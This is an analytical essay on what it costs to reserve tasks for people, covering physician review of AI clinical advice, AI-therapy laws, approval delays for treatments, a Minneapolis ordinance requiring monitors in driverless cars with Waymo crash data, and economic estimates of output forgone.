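In April 2026 the researchers ran a randomised trial with 101 American physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to the language model GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Because every physician worked under all three conditions, in varying order, differences in their skill could not explain the results. Plans scored higher for including needed actions and avoiding harmful ones, and severe errors counted 24 times as much as mild ones.

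Physicians' plans improved when they had access to AI, but still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. Some physicians never used the model, and the rest sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case. Wu and colleagues read the transcripts and found that GPT-5.4 had suggested many appropriate actions that the physicians left out. Adding all its recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans or the recommendations alone, so the physicians evidently knew things that the model had missed.

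Doctors who must approve an AI system's plan can therefore make it worse by removing parts of it. Since most severe errors are omissions, it might help to let doctors add to the plan freely but require a reason for each deletion. The trial didn't test such a rule, and it would be a bad rule for a system that often recommends dangerous treatments.

Part of the gap between doctors and AI may come from how doctors write. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it, and a busy physician may not write down routine advice about when to come back. But the main conclusions held when the researchers left out whole categories of action, such as counselling.

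Two earlier trials used GPT-4, a much older model. In 2024 Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and that physicians with access did significantly worse than GPT-4 alone. One suggested explanation was that the physicians had little practice using it.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to improve how physicians and AI work together, using a version of GPT-4 that gave its own assessment, compared it with the physician's, and pointed out where they disagreed. The trial's 70 physicians scored 75 percent with ordinary resources, 82 percent when they consulted the model after forming their own view, and 85 percent when they saw its view first. The model alone scored 90 percent according to the paper's summary and 87 percent according to its detailed results. Its lead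 over the physicians who used it was not statistically significant, but the researchers scored only 30 of its answers, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference of a few points.

Even in the faster of the two arrangements, physicians took about ten and a half minutes per case, or 175 hours per 1,000 cases. If the physician and model together are no better than the model alone, requiring the physician adds those hours without improving the diagnosis. The arrangement does bring a gain of 7 to 10 points when the alternative is a physician working alone.

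A doctor's involvement can also change the AI system's output. Everett and colleagues instructed their model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it was copying from that answer anyway. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. When the researchers supplied an expert's reasoning, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, partly because the expert's list already contained it. When they supplied plausible reasoning that missed the diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often.

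The models varied widely around that average. The older GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected. A hospital can avoid the problem by having the software record its answer before the doctor enters one. This fits Berger and colleagues' finding that independent judgements work better than shared ones.

The second opinion can also come from another AI model. In the NOHARM tests, models that revised another model's answer did 2.6 points better on average than models that revised their own. The choice of final reviewer mattered more, and a badly chosen combination could do worse than a single model.

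### The patient with no doctor

Wu and colleagues also calculated that doing nothing for the patient carried the potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases, a higher rate than for any AI system they tested. Among 1,000 such patients with no access to care, that would be 370 cases. Following the worst system's advice would reduce the number to 246, and following the best system's would reduce it to 29. Unreviewed AI would therefore prevent between 124 and 341 cases of potentially severe harm.

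The same AI system could harm patients who would otherwise see a specialist. The benchmark gives no error rate for specialists, because specialists wrote the answer key. Suppose they make severe errors in 20 of every 1,000 cases. The best AI system would then make 9 more severe errors per 1,000 cases than specialists, and the worst would make 226 more.

Most services would reach both kinds of patient. Let *d* be the rate of severe errors with no care, *m* the rate with AI alone, and *s* the rate with a specialist. If a share *u* of the AI system's users would otherwise get no care, and the rest would see a specialist, AI reduces the total number of severe errors when

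*u* > (*m* − *s*) / (*d* − *s*).

With the assumed 2 percent for specialists, the best system provides a net benefit if more than about 3 percent of its users would otherwise go without care, and the worst does so only if more than about 65 percent would. A single national rule requiring physician sign-off could therefore save lives in a city with many specialists but lead to deaths in a county with none.

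These figures probably overstate the benefit of AI. The researchers warn that the rates are indicators for a chosen set of cases and don't measure how often real patients come to harm. A primary care doctor had found each case puzzling enough to ask a specialist, whereas many people who can't find a doctor have simpler complaints that would clear up without treatment. Someone who does nothing at first may also go to an emergency room if symptoms get worse.

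The calculation also assumes that somebody carries out the advice. A patient cannot order a blood test or write a prescription, so good advice may achieve little unless the law lets the software act, as Utah is trying with prescription renewals. Patients may also describe their symptoms less clearly than a doctor's written summary does. Lopez and colleagues cite research in which language models did well on their own but failed to help members of the public identify their condition or decide where to seek care.

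*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) adds that most image-reading systems lose some accuracy outside the hospitals that supplied their training data, and some fail badly. For example, software trained to find fractures in patients of mixed ages has mistaken healthy children's wrists for broken ones because growing bones look different, a failure that a written case would not reveal.

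Toma and Yusupov also estimate that complete diagnostic coverage would take 50,000 to 150,000 separate programs, and that the devices regulators have cleared cover less than 1 percent of this. That is a good reason to doubt that narrow programs will replace doctors, but a weaker reason to doubt that language models will, because they can consider many diseases at once. Against language models, Toma and Yusupov cite a test in which one of five models mistook a stroke caused by a blockage for a bleed, an error that could kill. The test used a single brain scan, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often.

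In some places patients already rely on AI without a doctor. Tanzania has one of the world's highest burdens of tuberculosis and few radiologists. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes chest X-ray software there that can decide who needs further testing with no trained reader on site. In an early validation study, the software gave a person with tuberculosis a higher score than a person without it about 84 percent of the time. The software is far from perfect, but requiring a radiologist to read every X-ray would leave most of them unread.

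Brown and Yamoah object more to how programmes treat patients than to the software's accuracy. Nobody tells patients that software has read their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and they have no formal way to ask for a human check. If the software misses their tuberculosis, they may go home untreated and infect others. A screening programme could give patients this information and send doubtful X-rays to a radiologist elsewhere, without putting a human reader at every site.

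### What American device law holds back

In the United States, software that diagnoses disease or recommends treatment generally counts as a medical device, and the FDA reviews it before sale. Arnold & Porter's *FDA cuts red tape on clinical decision support software* (2026) describes an exemption from review for software that makes recommendations to a health professional who can independently check the basis for them and does not primarily rely on them. In January 2026 the FDA widened this exemption in practice by saying it would not enforce the rules against some software that gives only one recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate. According to Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026), the agency still oversees software that substitutes for clinical judgement or influences urgent care.

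The exemption gives companies a strong incentive to keep a doctor involved without requiring them to, because a company that removes the doctor has to go through review. Software for patients who have no doctor cannot qualify, because no professional is there to check it. Those patients can still ask a general-purpose chatbot, which usually falls outside device law if its maker does not market it for medical use. But the specialised tools that made the fewest severe errors in NOHARM go to doctors.

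The FDA has not yet decided how it will review generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking how to assess the risks of generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety, arguing that a tool's maker is best placed to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That position is hard to reconcile with an exemption that depends on the doctor checking the tool.

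Two physicians argue in RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* that device review keeps useful AI from Americans. A review they cite found that 97 percent of AI devices for eye disease were available in the European Union and 8 percent in the United States. Harrison.ai's chest X-ray program can report 124 kinds of finding abroad but five in the United States. A skin-cancer detector reached Europe and Australia three years before the FDA authorised it. The physicians disclose ties to Harrison.ai, whose petition for an easier route the FDA had rejected.

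The gaps are large, but they don't measure lost health. Some companies may never have applied in the United States, and the comparison doesn't show whether patients abroad did better because of the extra devices. Any delay also came from the approval process, not from a rule requiring a doctor's signature.

Approval doesn't guarantee use, either. *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* (Trang, 2025) reports that the FDA had approved more than 1,000 devices that use AI but that adoption remained low, as far as the data showed. A mandate could be partly to blame, because a hospital saves little on a program that reads scans if a radiologist must read them again. Price, insurance payments and doubts about usefulness could also explain it. Language models have spread much faster. Wu and colleagues report that 66 percent of American physicians use them, and cite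 an industry estimate that in 2025 more than 100 million Americans received care from a physician who had used a specialised medical one.

Much of this software has never been through device review. It reached patients before anyone had systematically tested how much harm it might do, so the critics' account of a cautious regulator holding back a proven product does not apply to it. The main safeguard is the doctor, who may be too busy to check the software, and nobody is well placed to find a hidden fault. If the software is good, however, patients have gained several years of benefit that a strict regulator would have delayed.

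Several proposals offer alternatives to either full review or no review. Trang describes a plan by four health policy experts to license AI systems much as states license doctors. A system would have to pass performance tests, operate under supervision, and stay within a defined scope, and a board would hear complaints about it. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres build for their own use.

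The FDA is also trying a faster route in a pilot called TEMPO. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) explains that selected companies may offer devices for certain chronic conditions without prior authorisation while they collect data on results. The agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for these uses.

### State limits on AI therapy

Therapy is the clearest case of American law reserving a medical task for people. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which the governor signed in August 2025, has the stated purpose of protecting people from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Professionals may still use AI for administrative and supplementary work. National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025)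 says the law is also meant to protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers. The law closely fits Yandle's account of rules that have both a public and a private purpose.

Nevada passed a similar law that year. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as the next to act. Tennessee's law is narrower than the others, since it bars advertising AI systems as qualified mental health professionals.

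Rhode Island's law on AI in mental health care took effect on 22 June 2026, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). The amended bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026), allows only licensed people to provide or advertise therapy. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions or determine treatment plans, but it may talk directly to a client if the client consents and a licensed professional has taken on their care. The professional remains responsible for clinical judgement and reasonable oversight, but not for the design or output of the vendor's software.

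The Rhode Island act exempts AI tools that the FDA has cleared, along with approved research and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. The exemption for cleared tools has little practical effect so far. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page published by an app company, counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI devices in September and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition. A company that wants to offer AI therapy without a professional therefore has to wait for FDA clearance, while a general chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy can keep talking to the same people.

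The evidence on what patients use instead is limited. Gardner and Singer describe people without a doctor turning to general chatbots, but do not show how many would have chosen a specialised therapy product if the law had allowed one. Researchers could compare chatbot use, waiting times and psychiatric emergencies in Illinois and neighbouring states before and after August 2025.

The claim that AI does better than the alternative is also less well supported in mental health care than in the rest of medicine. NOHARM's ten specialties do not include psychiatry, and good advice about a kidney problem is weak evidence that software can respond safely to someone who is suicidal. Some better evidence may come from the TEMPO pilot. MedTech Dive reports that the company Limbic will use it to offer cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, by telephone with an AI voice agent,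 overseen by a clinician. Limbic's head says the service is meant to ease the shortage of professionals, but how much it helps will depend on how many patients one clinician can oversee.

### What a year's delay to a treatment costs

Critics also fear that human-role mandates will slow research and delay treatments for everyone. Suppose a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year if every suitable patient took it, and another tenth of those patients start taking it each year. It would save 1,000 lives in its first year, 2,000 in its second, and 10,000 a year from its tenth year on. A one-year delay would push back every step of this growth, so the drug would save 1,000 fewer lives in each of the ten years after its original launch date. The total loss would be 10,000 lives, rather than only the 1,000 from the first year.

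The loss is smaller if a better drug replaces this one. If that happens after five years, whether or not this one was late, the delay causes 5,000 deaths. If the drug doesn't work, the delay does no harm and may spare people its side effects.

American rules reserve some research roles for people. An ethics committee of at least five members must approve a drug trial, and a qualified investigator must supervise it. A company must also normally wait 30 days after filing its plans with the FDA before it can test a new drug on people. If that wait postponed the drug above by a full 30 days, about 820 more people would eventually die. None of these rules stops software from proposing a molecule, planning a laboratory experiment or analysing the results.

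In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, announced that it would not consider grant applications substantially developed by AI. It also capped applications at six per investigator per year, which few had exceeded. The policy may make scientists spend more time writing applications, but it doesn't stop them from using AI in the research itself. There is no good estimate of any delay to treatments.

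According to RealClearHealth, the FDA said in its 2027 budget request that the process for starting early trials is duplicative and time-consuming, and has helped push early research to China and Australia. The agency proposed a faster route for some studies. This is evidence that paperwork slows trials, but the paperwork is the same whether a person or an AI system designed the drug. If a company avoids the wait by running its first trial in Australia, the United States loses the research, but the drug may reach patients just as soon.

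Trials and manufacturing often take much longer than human approvals. Suppose a drug takes twelve years in all: four to discover, six to test and two to bring into mass production. AI that cut discovery to one year would shorten the total to nine, and even instant discovery would leave eight. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however quickly software can analyse the data. If human approvals take up three months of the testing period, removing them would shorten the nine years by only those three months, but for this drug that would still save 2,500 lives.

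Removing an approval saves no time if something else is holding up the drug. If a factory will not be ready for 18 months, an approval that takes six of those months does not delay the first delivery. If the factory can supply only a tenth of patients in its first year, most patients will have to wait even if every regulator approves the drug immediately.

The balance could change as AI systems propose more treatments than people can review. An ethics committee that can review 20 trial plans a month but receives 50 would have 360 waiting after a year, which is 18 months of work. At that point the committee would cause much of the delay, and software that screened the plans could save many lives. More committees would also help, but with 50 new trials a month, volunteers might run short before reviewers did.

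## What requiring a person in driverless cars costs in crashes

Driverless taxis allow a firmer estimate of a mandate's harm than medicine does. American companies must report their driverless cars' crashes to the federal government, and Waymo, the best-known operator and a sister company of Google, also publishes its mileage.

### The Minneapolis ordinance

In September 2026, four members of the Minneapolis City Council proposed requiring a human monitor in every driverless ride vehicle in the city. The monitor would be a licensed driver who sat in the driver's seat, could take over the steering and brakes immediately, and earned at least the minimum wage. The rule would have taken effect in October 2027. *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that no other American city had proposed such a rule.

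*Minneapolis to consider requiring drivers in automated cars* (Timar-Wilcox, 2026) reports that the ordinance's sponsors wanted to protect traffic safety and the jobs of thousands of Uber and Lyft drivers. Minnesota has no specific law on driverless cars, and a state bill that would have required a human operator while officials worked out a policy had stalled in March. Robin Wonsley, one of the sponsors, therefore presented the ordinance as basic protection until the city had fuller rules. Waymo called it "a de facto ban". The company was still testing its cars in the city with people behind the wheel and had not begun carrying customers.

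The council passed the ordinance on 1 October, and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. His spokesperson had already called it "a back door ban" that would tempt the state to overrule the city, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). On 15 October seven members voted to override the veto, two short of the nine needed. Drivers in Minneapolis needed a new law, unlike those in Massachusetts. Supporters plan to try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

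### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
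|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |

The first row means that Waymo's cars were in about 3 serious crashes, while average drivers would have been in about 58. The figures include every crash of the given kind, whoever was at fault.

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. For crashes with any injury, it adjusts for the 32 percent that people never report to the police. It doesn't adjust for this in crashes with serious injuries, so if some of those go unreported too, the human rate in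 the first row is too low.

The benchmark counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The rate for each driver is the one that should be compared with a Waymo car's. Because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, counting crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

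Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. Injury crashes at intersections were 96 percent rarer than with human drivers, and crashes that injured pedestrians were 92 percent rarer. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any type. The reduction has been smallest for rear-end collisions, which in the data to June 2026 were only 48 percent rarer and made up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

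The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and counted only the 22 percent that they judged a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

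The two analyses agree closely on the percentage reduction in injury crashes, but they imply different numbers of crashes avoided. The human rate was 1.49 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study and 3.77 in Waymo's benchmark. Without Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes, its benchmark would be about 2.6, still 1.7 times the IIHS figure. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the extra weight Waymo's benchmark gives to busy districts. That weighting is reasonable if Waymo's cars drive there. If the serious-injury benchmark were also 1.7 times too high, Waymo would have avoided about 31 serious crashes rather than 55.

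### What the record leaves out

Critics complain that most of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. The IIHS study only partly resolves this problem, because it also relied on Waymo's mileage data. No national rule requires companies to report how far their driverless cars travel. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. Its results are consistent with Waymo's, though this method cannot show how often the cars crash.

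The 95 percent figure is also based on very few serious crashes. When Waymo cannot get a police report in time, it lists the severity of the crash as unknown. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to about 90 percent. That would still be a very large improvement, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

Deaths are rarer still. At the human rate in the IIHS data, average drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, and it does not report deaths separately.

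The record covers only some kinds of driving. Waymo's cars drive on roads the company has mapped in advance, and the comparison excludes freeways. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the results are weak evidence about how the cars would do in a Minneapolis winter.

Waymo has also recalled cars over faults that may not show up in average crash rates. Some cars passed stopped school buses. The company recalled its entire American fleet over a separate software fault that could make cars drive at speed through freeway work zones. The comparison excludes freeways, so it would not count any crashes from that fault. It also would not count harm caused by stalled cars delaying an ambulance, which could have happened when Waymo vehicles blocked San Francisco streets during a power cut in 2025.

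About half the Waymo cars in the crashes that IIHS counted were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. This explains part of the reduction in injuries, but not the 82 percent drop in crashes that set off an airbag, because airbags deploy in empty cars too.

Finally, an estimate of a mandate's effect on crashes should compare automated cars with the people who would otherwise be driving, including those who are drunk, tired or distracted. BikeMN's *Connected and autonomous vehicles policy position*, from a Minnesota cyclists' group, argues that automated cars should be the best operators on the road, not just better than the average driver. That is a sensible goal for engineers, but it is the wrong baseline for this estimate.

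### How a monitor could lead to more crashes

Fifty-five serious crashes avoided over 271.3 million miles is about 0.2 per million miles. Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so it drove about 100 million in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. At 4 million a week, its cars would drive 208 million miles a year and avoid about 42 serious crashes. If a national rule halved the service and average human drivers drove all the lost miles, there would be about 21 more serious crashes a year.

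A driverless car with a monitor keeps its safety advantage because the software still does the driving, and the monitor might even prevent a few more crashes. The requirement does harm because paying a monitor in every car raises the cost of each ride. Fares rise or the company offers fewer rides, and some passengers travel in a more dangerous way instead.

Suppose a monitor earns $16 an hour and the car completes two rides an hour. The wage adds $8 to the cost of each ride. If the company passes on the full amount, and each extra dollar reduces ridership by 5 percent of its original level, the service shrinks by 40 percent and prevents about 17 fewer crashes a year. If the company pays the wage itself, as it does when it tests cars with a person at the wheel, the service might not shrink at all. If Waymo is right that the rule amounts to a ban, the service closes and prevents 42 fewer crashes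 a year.

A monitor could also attract some riders. Rogelberg cites a Pew Research Center poll from February 2026 in which 71 percent of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car. Some of them might ride if a person sat in the front seat, which would partly offset the effect of higher fares. But disability advocates told Minnesota legislators that driverless cars could help people whom human drivers discriminate against, and those passengers might value the service less with a person in the car.

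What people do instead of taking a driverless ride matters just as much. Let *M* be the miles the service would drive each year without the rule, in millions, *f* the share of those miles lost because of the rule, and *k* the share of the lost miles that average human drivers take over. Let *h* and *w* be the serious crashes per million miles for human drivers and for Waymo. If the other lost trips simply don't happen, then

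additional serious crashes a year = *f* × *M* × (*k* × *h* − *w*).

With half the service lost and *k* equal to 1, the result is about 21. If human drivers take over only half of the lost miles, it falls to about 10. It reaches zero when they take over about 5 percent, and below that the rule would prevent crashes by reducing traffic. Teoh and colleagues warn that driverless taxis could add enough traffic to reduce or reverse their benefit. Reversing it for serious injuries would require almost all of the taxis' miles to be new travel, unless the extra traffic also made other people's driving more dangerous.

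The trip that replaces a driverless ride might also be safer or more dangerous than one with an average driver. Taking a bus is probably much safer, and driving home drunk is far more dangerous. Many riders would switch to Uber or Lyft, but Waymo says there is no public data for a broad comparison with ride-hail drivers. Better evidence could come from surveys asking Waymo passengers how they would have travelled otherwise, or from tracking trips and crashes in a city that changed its rule.

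Monitors could offset some of these losses by preventing some of the crashes that Waymo's cars still have. But even if they prevented every remaining serious crash, that would be only about two a year at the service's current size. They probably wouldn't do that well. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that supervising partly automated cars is monotonous, wears down people's attention, and leads many drivers to trust the technology too much. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had a safety driver in the seat. Monitors might be more useful if a new fault affected the whole fleet, but a company could guard against that by putting them in a few cars.

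The calculation also shows that the ordinance's two aims conflict. If Waymo hired monitors and kept the service at full size, the ordinance would cause few additional crashes, but Uber and Lyft drivers would face the same competition. Keeping more driverless cars off the road would protect more of those drivers' work but also allow more crashes.

Waymo's roughly 4,000 driverless cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or about 1,000 miles each. If a fleet of 100 cars in Minneapolis drove as much per car and had the same safety advantage, it would avoid about one serious crash a year. The ordinance's effect on crashes would therefore have been small at first, but larger if the service grew or other cities copied the rule.

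### Deploying before the cars are nearly perfect

In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report from the research institute RAND, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing automated cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They modelled hundreds of possible futures, varying how fast the cars spread and improved. Early deployment saved more lives in the long run in every future, and in some it saved more than half a million. People would start to benefit sooner, and the cars would improve through use.

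The results came from a model built before any company ran a large driverless service, so they depend on the model's assumptions about how the technology would develop. Teoh and colleagues point out that two notorious crashes were enough to shut down the programmes of Uber, whose car crashed in Tempe, and Cruise, whose car dragged a pedestrian. Deploying cars that are only 10 percent safer would give the public many more such crashes to react to.

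Waymo still cites the RAND study when asked why it does not wait for perfection, but its cars' rate of injury crashes on city streets is now 82 percent below the human benchmark. That is better than the 75 percent reduction RAND treated as a strict standard, although RAND was counting deaths, and there is still little evidence on those. In a snowy city such as Minneapolis, a temporary human monitor during the first winter would be easier to defend than a permanent one, because it would address a risk that Waymo's record does not yet cover.

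## How much economic output is forgone when tasks are reserved for people

A monitor in a driverless taxi could be doing other work, and so could a doctor who rereads a scan that software has already read correctly. Across an economy, the time spent this way could be worth a great deal, but nobody has published a direct estimate of the output lost to human-role mandates. Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank, estimated the loss from an earlier version of Colorado's AI law at over $4 billion in 2030, but it modeled the burden of compliance rather than the effect of reserving tasks for people.

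The closest thing to an estimate is for Europe. In *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) simulated AI's effect on 31 countries and found that it would raise productivity by about 1.1 percent over five years. National licensing and training rules for particular occupations would remove about 15 percent of that gain, and the EU AI Act would remove about another 15 percent. Those rules, the Act and privacy law would together remove well over 30 percent.

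These losses assume that each rule halves the share of affected work that AI can do, because the researchers did not know how far the rules discourage AI use. Their calculation is roughly linear, so a rule that cut this share by a tenth would reduce the gain by about 3 percent, and one that kept AI out entirely would reduce it by about 30 percent. The rules also do much besides requiring a person. The AI Act, for example, imposes reporting duties on the makers of large models.

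A better estimate needs separate figures for how much output AI would add without mandates and how much of that gain would come from tasks that mandates reserve for people.

### Small changes: a share times a saving

For small improvements, economists use Charles Hulten's 1978 theorem, which holds that when some tasks become cheaper, total output rises by those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the percentage cost saving. Suppose an economy spends $20 of every $100 on tasks that AI makes 30 percent cheaper. The same output now costs $94, and the $6 saved can pay for more output, so GDP rises by about 6 percent. If the law reserves a quarter of those tasks for people, AI saves only $4.50, and the economy forgoes about 1.5 percent of GDP.

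The theorem assumes competitive markets. It also leaves out the effect on output of firms rearranging work as costs change, which is very small when the cost changes are small.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) used Hulten's theorem to predict that AI would raise US total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. He estimated that AI could do 19.9 percent of the economy's tasks, weighted by wages, and that using it would be profitable in 23 percent of those. In these profitable tasks, AI would cut labour costs by 27 percent, and therefore total costs by about 14 percent. Multiplying 19.9 percent, 23 percent and the total cost saving gives 0.66 percent. On these estimates, reserving a quarter of the profitable tasks for people would forgo less than 0.2 percent of GDP.

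Those inputs are out of date. The 23 percent came from a study of image-recognition systems that each firm would build and run itself, typically for $2–3 million. Misch and colleagues note that the share in the same study rises to around 80 percent if AI becomes much cheaper, for instance because firms can buy it from specialist suppliers. That change alone would raise Acemoglu's estimate to 2.3 percent. He also wrote, in Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024), that helping physicians with diagnosis would take far more reliable AI than "gimmicks such as large language models". Language models have since outscored physicians in the Stanford tests of medical advice.

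Other economists reached much larger figures with the same method. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with different inputs and estimated roughly 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure, according to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, based on how people use Claude. Francesco Filippucci and colleagues estimate up to 1.3 points a year for the United States. According to Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026), an extra 1.3 points a year would make a $32 trillion economy about 13 percent, or $4.16 trillion, larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been.

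The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) describes a mid-range estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model. In it, AI affects about 10 percent of GDP at first and 15 percent after two decades, while savings on labour costs grow from 25 to 40 percent. If labour is a little over half of costs, as Acemoglu assumed, those figures imply a gain of about 1.3 percent at first and 3.2 percent later.

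### How much work the law reserves

*Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) has the best data on the share of work reserved for people. It used three language models to classify 23,850 tasks in 923 American occupations by how much thinking and physical action each requires and what rules restrict the use of AI. Statutes restrict AI in tasks that take up 8.0 percent of labour time, and professional standards or the threat of liability restrict it in another 11.5 percent.

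Much of the restricted work is physical, such as surgery or cutting hair, and software could not do it anyway. Desk work that current AI could do takes up 44.7 percent of labour time, or 40.2 percent excluding restricted tasks. Rules and standards therefore reserve about a tenth of this desk work for people.

The estimate of a tenth is probably too low for human-role mandates. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga asked whether a rule stops a licensed professional from using AI as an aid, and most rules don't. By that test, a law that requires a physician to approve every refusal of treatment restricts very little, because the physician may consult software first, yet the law still bars leaving the decision to AI. On the other hand, their count includes professional standards that no law imposes, which raises the estimate.

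The European simulation suggests a higher figure. If halving AI's reach in licensed occupations costs 15 percent of the gain, those occupations must supply about 30 percent of it. That is probably too high, because the law seldom reserves everything that a licensed worker does. With 10 and 30 percent as rough limits, Hulten's theorem gives these losses after ten years:

| Estimate of AI's effect | Total gain | Forgone if the law reserves 10% of it | Forgone if the law reserves 30% of it |
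|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| Aghion and Bunel | about 7% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Filippucci and colleagues, highest | about 13% | 1.3% | 3.9% |

In a $32 trillion economy, the losses range from about $20 billion to $1.2 trillion a year. Most of that range comes from disagreement about the total gain from AI, for which estimates differ by a factor of 20, while the shares reserved for people by law differ by a factor of three.

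The table counts no savings from AI on reserved tasks, so it overstates the cost of a rule that requires only human review. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models jobs as producing a first draft, which AI can increasingly do, and checking it, part of which stays human because of certification and liability. If a claims office spends 80 percent of its hours drafting and 20 percent checking, a rule that keeps half the checking human reserves only 10 percent of the hours for people.

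### Large changes: the slowest task sets the limit

Hulten's theorem becomes unreliable when changes are large. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect an explosion in AI's capabilities but think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Even that would leave the economy a fifth to a third larger after ten years than 2 percent growth would.

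As AI makes some tasks very cheap, the economy spends a shrinking share of its income on them and a growing share on tasks that AI has not improved. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, trace this idea to William Baumol, who observed that fast-improving sectors such as farming shrink as a share of GDP while slow-improving services expand. In their model, growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Economists call such tasks weak links. A task that the law reserves for people can become a weak link even if software could do it well.

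How much a weak link limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At an elasticity of zero, tasks must come in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. At one or above, no task is essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3. They cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital, which in their model is an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. They also note that computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, although computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

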